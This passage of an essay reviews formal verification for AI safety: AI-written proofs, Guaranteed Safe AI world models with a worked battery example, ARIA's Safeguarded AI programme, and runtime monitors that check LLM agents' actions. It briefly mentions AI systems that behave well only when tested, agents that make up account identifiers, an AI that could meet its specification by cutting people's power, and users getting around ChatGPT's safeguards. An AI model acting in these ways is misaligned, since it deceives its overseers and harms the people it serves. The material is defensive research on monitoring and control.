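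Smaller projects show similar savings. Theorem translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of work. Doing it by hand would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a task that had taken three specialists five months.

Making proofs easier to produce also weakens the old objection that programs change faster than anyone can verify them. Donaldson recalls that re-verifying seL4 after adding one feature took about a person-year. If a model can redo a proof overnight, updates are much less of an obstacle to verification.

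### Does this help with networks?

AI helps where a proof exists but is hard to find or write out. Compact proofs are a good candidate, since researchers have had to write each one by hand. The Riemann proof also suggests that a machine may be able to find an argument before people understand it, so an AI prover might discover useful structure in a network that interpretability researchers have missed. AI can improve the verifiers too, as Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 competition shows.

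But a faster prover cannot shorten a proof that has to be long. In the worst case, each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so a prover that is a thousand times faster can handle only ten more ReLUs in the same time. It also cannot prove a false property, and the verification competition's benchmarks include many properties with known counterexamples.

The libraries have an advantage over trained networks because someone wrote each loop for a reason, and the loop's invariant is often a precise statement of that reason. Training sets a network's weights without such reasons, and the small errors that Gross and colleagues found in their transformers may cancel without any short explanation. It is hard to say how much of a large network works this way, but if most of it does, the success with software is little evidence that large networks can be verified.

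A proof can still involve a very large model if it concerns one computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes around 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

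The developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but this theorem doesn't cover how Llama behaves, so a harmful reply would also get a valid proof. FlashProve could still be useful alongside other certificates. A guarantee about one set of weights doesn't help a customer whose provider secretly serves another model, and FlashProve would detect the switch.

### Someone still has to write the specification

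The 123-library project avoided most of the specification work because "does not crash" means much the same thing for every program. Proving that a parser reads XML correctly would require a formal definition of correct reading. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that an AI system can start on a proof only after someone has defined how the application should behave.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that gives some idea of how much this matters. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in four software projects. Each bug broke a rule the code was supposed to follow. In one method, the model tried to prove the code correct in ordinary prose, with no proof checker. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule and eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. When it reviewed the code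 without attempting a proof, it found 20 with the rule supplied and 11 without.

The gap probably overstates the difficulty of specification, since naming the broken rule shows the model where to look. Newer models are also narrowing the gap. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs in blind code review, although recent models could recall from their training data most of the bugs disclosed before 2025.

Yang and colleagues tested the writing of specifications directly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to specify 164 short programming problems in Rocq. One of them is to sort every third element of a list and leave the rest alone. A correct specification has three conditions:

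- The output contains the same elements as the input.
- Elements at the other positions have not moved.
- The elements at every third position, starting from the first, are in increasing order.

Without the first condition, the input 9, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 2 could produce 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which satisfies the other two. A program that overwrote data with zeros could then be proved to meet the specification. To catch such gaps, the benchmark tests each specification on examples of right and wrong behaviour. A specification passes if a model can prove that the specification accepts all the right outputs and cannot prove that it accepts any of the wrong ones.

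The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems, or 28%, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed on two. Much of the failure may come from the proving. Even when experts wrote the specifications, the best prover among the six models could confirm all the right outputs for only 50 of the 164 problems, not far above Gemini's 46. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, before most of the progress in the table above, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

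A developer can sometimes derive the specification from something that already exists. When Theorem's *lf-lean* translated a textbook, it generated the correctness condition automatically from the Rocq source, since a translation is correct if it means the same as the original. This approach works for rewriting old software in a new language, and it would have worked for ACAS Xu, where the lookup table was the original. A chatbot has no original to match, and nobody has a formal definition of harmful conversation to use instead.

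June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security. The article also cites Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, whose firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws by testing the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his experience is consistent with the limits of such proofs, which show only that code meets its specification.

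### Correct proofs that do not fit together

Verifying a large system takes many theorems, and the system can still fail when all of them are correct. Suppose one proof shows that a parser returns at most 256 items, and another shows that a display routine never crashes on 255 or fewer. A program that passes the parser's output to the display routine can still crash on 256 items. The library proofs have this limitation because each covers only the way one test calls a library, and an application may call the same functions in a different order.

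The seL4 team hoped to divide its proof along small, fixed interfaces, but project members quoted by Donaldson found that interfaces were rarely small or stable. Donaldson also cites a study suggesting that proof length grows with the square of statement length. If so, a specification ten times as long would need a proof about a hundred times as long, which makes dividing the work more important.

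AI systems can combine some very large sets of proofs. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom announced a machine-checked version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry whose results build on one another. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean, and that Axiom had been unsure whether the definitions would stay consistent. But mathematicians had already spent two decades making those definitions fit together. The layers of a language model pass each other long lists of numbers that nobody designed, so a prover would have to invent the intermediate statements before it could combine them.

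## Guaranteed Safe AI: checking plans and actions against a model of the world

An AI system that runs a power grid or changes someone's flight booking can do harm outside the computer. Proving that its actions are safe therefore requires a mathematical description of how the world responds to them, which a proof about a software library does not need. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around such descriptions. Its co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex.

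A Guaranteed Safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier certifies that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. The ACAS Xu properties needed no world model because they only restricted single advisories, not what happened to the aircraft afterwards.

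The verifier can check the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, or it can check each output before anyone acts on it. If it checks outputs, the size of the AI doesn't matter, because a four-step plan is equally easy to check whether a person or a trillion-parameter model wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the world to be easier to model than the AI in some domains. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

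### A town, a battery and a cable

Suppose an AI system plans the electricity supply of a town with solar panels and a battery that holds 40 megawatt-hours (MWh). A cable from the national grid can deliver up to 15 MWh per hour. Each plan lists how much to import in each of the next four hours. The world model has two lines, where "demand" means what the town uses beyond its own solar power:

```
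stored after the hour  =  stored before + import − demand
demand                 =  forecast, give or take 2 MWh
```

The specification is that the stored energy stays between 0 and 40 MWh for every demand the model allows, and that no import exceeds 15 MWh. If the battery starts at 20 MWh, the verifier can check a plan with simple arithmetic:

| Hour | Forecast demand | Planned import | Stored energy afterwards |
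|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 23 to 27 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 24 to 32 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 16 to 28 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 12 to 28 |

The verifier accepts this plan. A cheaper plan that imports 6, 10, 12 and 12 MWh would leave 6 MWh in the battery if the forecasts were exactly right. In the worst case, the battery would end up 2 MWh short, causing a blackout, so the verifier rejects that plan.

The 2 MWh allowance is a limit with no probabilities attached, a kind of uncertainty economists call Knightian. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both this and ordinary probabilities, and to account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. If the probability that demand leaves the allowed range in any given hour is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever happened earlier, the certified plan works with a probability of at least 0.999^4, or 99.6%. Over a year of hourly steps, the same calculation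 gives a lower bound of only 0.02%.

The ranges also widen by 4 MWh every hour. After ten hours they would be as wide as the battery's whole capacity, so no plan longer than that could pass. The remedy is to certify a short plan, measure the battery and plan again. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting the time horizon in this way, and adding a monitor that checks whether observations still fit the world model and switches to a backup controller if they don't.

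A certificate can still cover the wrong property. If the AI could also disconnect neighbourhoods, it could keep the battery from running out by cutting off people's power. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a simple stand-in for what people want may work well until a capable system starts optimising for it.

### Grading the three components

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

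| | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | 1: improvised tests |
| Intermediate | 3: models of cause and effect, fully audited by experts | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 4: automated search for failures |
| Strong | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |
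| Highest | 5: no model, because the proof covers every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The town's specification is at level 3, and its world model would be too if engineers had audited it. The verifier is at level 10, since anyone can check the additions. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. But a high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level for another, because even a perfect proof about an untested simulator shows only that the simulator predicts no harm.

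The higher levels are mostly aspirations. Nobody has written down everything that people might want, and a proof that covers every possible world can establish little about what an action will cause. But a system can mix levels, for example by modelling its own sensors precisely and the people around it loosely.

### What ARIA's programme has changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since mid-2024. The programme, which Dalrymple directed, set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

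In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand that would have funded a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for this strand went to tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

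The tools include a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics and chance, and a database in which many AI agents can build proofs at once. Other teams work on interfaces that help people write and audit specifications. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists a call for economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how representative institutions could govern the technology. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications.

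Power grids are still a possible application. Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable, and proposes certificates that an AI system finds and a small program checks. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If the number falls at every step until the system settles, the system is stable. A second network can learn such a function, but someone must then prove that the number falls from every state in the region. This is again a proof about neural networks, though they usually have far fewer inputs than an image classifier.

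For cybersecurity, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, and one of the test systems was a manned helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), issued on 20 May, is a call for cybersecurity proposals. According to the programme's funding page, ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches, expects to fund a small number of projects and may make no awards in some rounds.

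Ammann's plan includes no finished demonstration, on a power grid or anywhere else. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure. The move towards cybersecurity is sensible, but it postpones the hardest test of the original idea, which is whether anyone can build an adequate model of a grid or an economy. A verified firewall would be weak evidence that they can, because a firewall handles packets of data, which engineers can describe exactly.

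### Checking an agent's actions one at a time

Runtime enforcement, which checks each action an agent proposes before carrying it out, is the working technique most similar to the gatekeeper. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, describes runtime monitoring as the only approach with demonstrated use in production. Its example is LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses. LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. But it combines detectors for jailbreaks and misaligned reasoning with a scanner for insecure code, so its results are evidence that filtering helps, but not that formal guarantees work in production.

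Researchers have built formal monitors. One of them, AgentSpec, checks each explicit rule in milliseconds and prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. Its guarantees, like those of the other monitors in the survey, cover only one step or a short horizon. Tools that check a whole plan in advance can look further ahead, but they need a fixed workflow, and most agents decide what to do next as results come in. The verified plans in the survey also have only 5 to 30 actions.

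In the town, a check that looks only one hour ahead could let the battery fall to 1 MWh at the end of the second hour, because the battery would not yet be empty. Demand in the third hour is likely to be 18 MWh and the cable can deliver only 15, so a blackout would be almost unavoidable. To prevent this, the monitor has to identify states that lead to unsafe ones later, as the monitor derived for TaxiNet did by working backwards from unsafe states.

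ProbGuard, another system in the survey, predicts violations further in advance by learning from past runs how an agent tends to behave. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. With household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. But its forecasts are based on past runs, so they may fail when the agent or its surroundings change.

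### Rules that are well formed and wrong

A monitor also needs rules in a formal language, but most people write them in ordinary language, so developers increasingly use language models to translate them. The survey cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for such problems. The output was well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%.

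The gap arises because a program can check grammar without knowing what the writer meant. Take the rule "Verify the customer's identity before changing a booking" and two possible translations:

```
A:  whenever a booking changes, a verification happens eventually
B:  no booking changes until a verification has happened
```

Both are easy to write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. But A lets the agent change the booking first and verify the customer afterwards. B is closer, but it still lets the agent verify one customer and then change another's booking. A monitor would enforce the rule as written, so it would not correct any of these errors.

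GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better. For temporal logic, the survey reports that the meaning was correct in 44% to 86% of cases, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. Because the PDDL figures rest on one benchmark, the survey gives them its lowest certainty rating, the same rating it gives seven of its nine main claims. One person chose the survey's studies, and a later check found that 11 relevant papers were missing.

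### Blocking unsafe actions on τ-Bench

Blocking an unsafe action does not complete the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents complete tasks and how often they do so safely on τ-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks three times each. An agent completes a task if the company's database ends up in the right state. It does so safely if it also verifies the customer's identity, gets explicit consent for irreversible changes and never makes up information such as an account number.

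The table compares agents that acted directly with agents whose proposals went through a planner and a policy checker first.

| Model and setting | Completed, no checks | Completed safely, no checks | Completed, with checks | Completed safely, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
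| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In one setting, with GPT-OSS-20B acting in the shop, the checker intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. But the agents almost never completed a task safely, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the checker as without it. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find an acceptable alternative.

A checker that intercepts most forbidden actions can still let some through in many tasks. If an agent proposed ten forbidden actions during a task and the checker had an independent 94% chance of catching each, it would catch all ten only 54% of the time. The published rate is also hard to interpret because it seems to leave out many cases of made-up identifiers, which Sah and colleagues found in 93.7% of the same model's shop episodes.

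The table in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* shows that safe completion was the same or slightly higher with checks in all four settings, which doesn't support the paper's summary that enforcement reduced it. Safe completion was close to zero with or without checks, and the two small models tested failed most of the tasks either way. The checker was the same language model with a different prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about formal rules. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing part of the checker with ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result.

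Agent-C, a system in the survey that does use formal rules, had better results on airline and shop tasks. It uses constrained decoding to steer the model towards an allowed action instead of rejecting a forbidden one afterwards. With Agent-C, the share of cases in which GPT-5 followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcing rules therefore need not make an agent less useful, at least when the rules are simple and the agent is competent.

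### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof applies to a symbolic description of the world, and that such descriptions poorly capture the physical world, where the danger lies. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

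They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and needs only the detail that the specification requires. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This answer works well for the town's battery, where an engineer can inspect two lines and argue about the 2 MWh. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That argument is weaker, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas the verifier's model must be right about every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

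Dickson's second objection is that even with perfect rules, a prover would need to know the starting conditions, and nobody can measure the real world in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They propose using cautious ranges for whatever nobody has measured, but wider ranges make the verifier reject more plans. If the forecast error in the town were 6 MWh instead of 2, the range after four hours would be 48 MWh wide, and no four-hour plan could pass.

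An AI system could also learn the model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites methods that measure the error this simplification introduces, but the combined system is still a proposal.

The two sides disagree most about biology. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that checks whether the risk from a requested DNA sequence stays below a safe limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this sort would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much smaller goal, a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Engineers might well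 achieve that, because it depends largely on the machine and its software, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

People are hard to model too. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest defining a set of things a person might do and requiring safety for all of them. The set is hard to choose, because no navigation system is safe if drivers might turn off the road at any moment, but a proof that excludes this behaviour does not cover drivers who do it. For a chatbot, the set would have to cover whatever users might do with an answer, which again raises the problem of specifying harm.

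Some critics think missing science is not the only limit. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the barriers to specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, and reports that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a co-author of Tegmark's replies to a similar argument that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, since engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The reply is right that worst-case results do not rule out verifying particular systems, as the ACAS Xu networks show. Another commenter, who favours software that carries its own proofs, still finds the proposals "wildly unrealistic". The co-author also expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026 and to make safety applications possible. Machine-written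 proofs have become far easier to produce since then, but they do not supply the missing facts about cells or people.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but thinks that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tegmark's answer, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, is to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. He also describes turning a network that had learned to add numbers into ordinary code and proving the code correct, though addition has an exact definition to check the code against.

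### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can draw on tests, monitoring and expert judgement, and does not need a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to make a case for safety, but they insist that it include numbers, such as a limit on how often accidents of a given size may happen.

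They accept that evidence alone can sometimes provide such numbers. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. Engineers can also multiply the failure rates of redundant components, but the safety case must then justify assuming that the components fail independently, since fog could blind two sensors at once.

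Dalrymple and colleagues' main worry about evidence from testing is that conditions change after the test. Other drivers may behave differently once they are used to automated cars, and an advanced AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They point out that OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

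A safety case can combine a proof with evidence for the proof's assumptions. For the town's electricity supply, the safety case might contain the verifier's certificates, several years of forecast errors and tests of the backup controller. A regulator who doubted the 2 MWh allowance could compare it with the forecast errors on the coldest days and demand a larger allowance.
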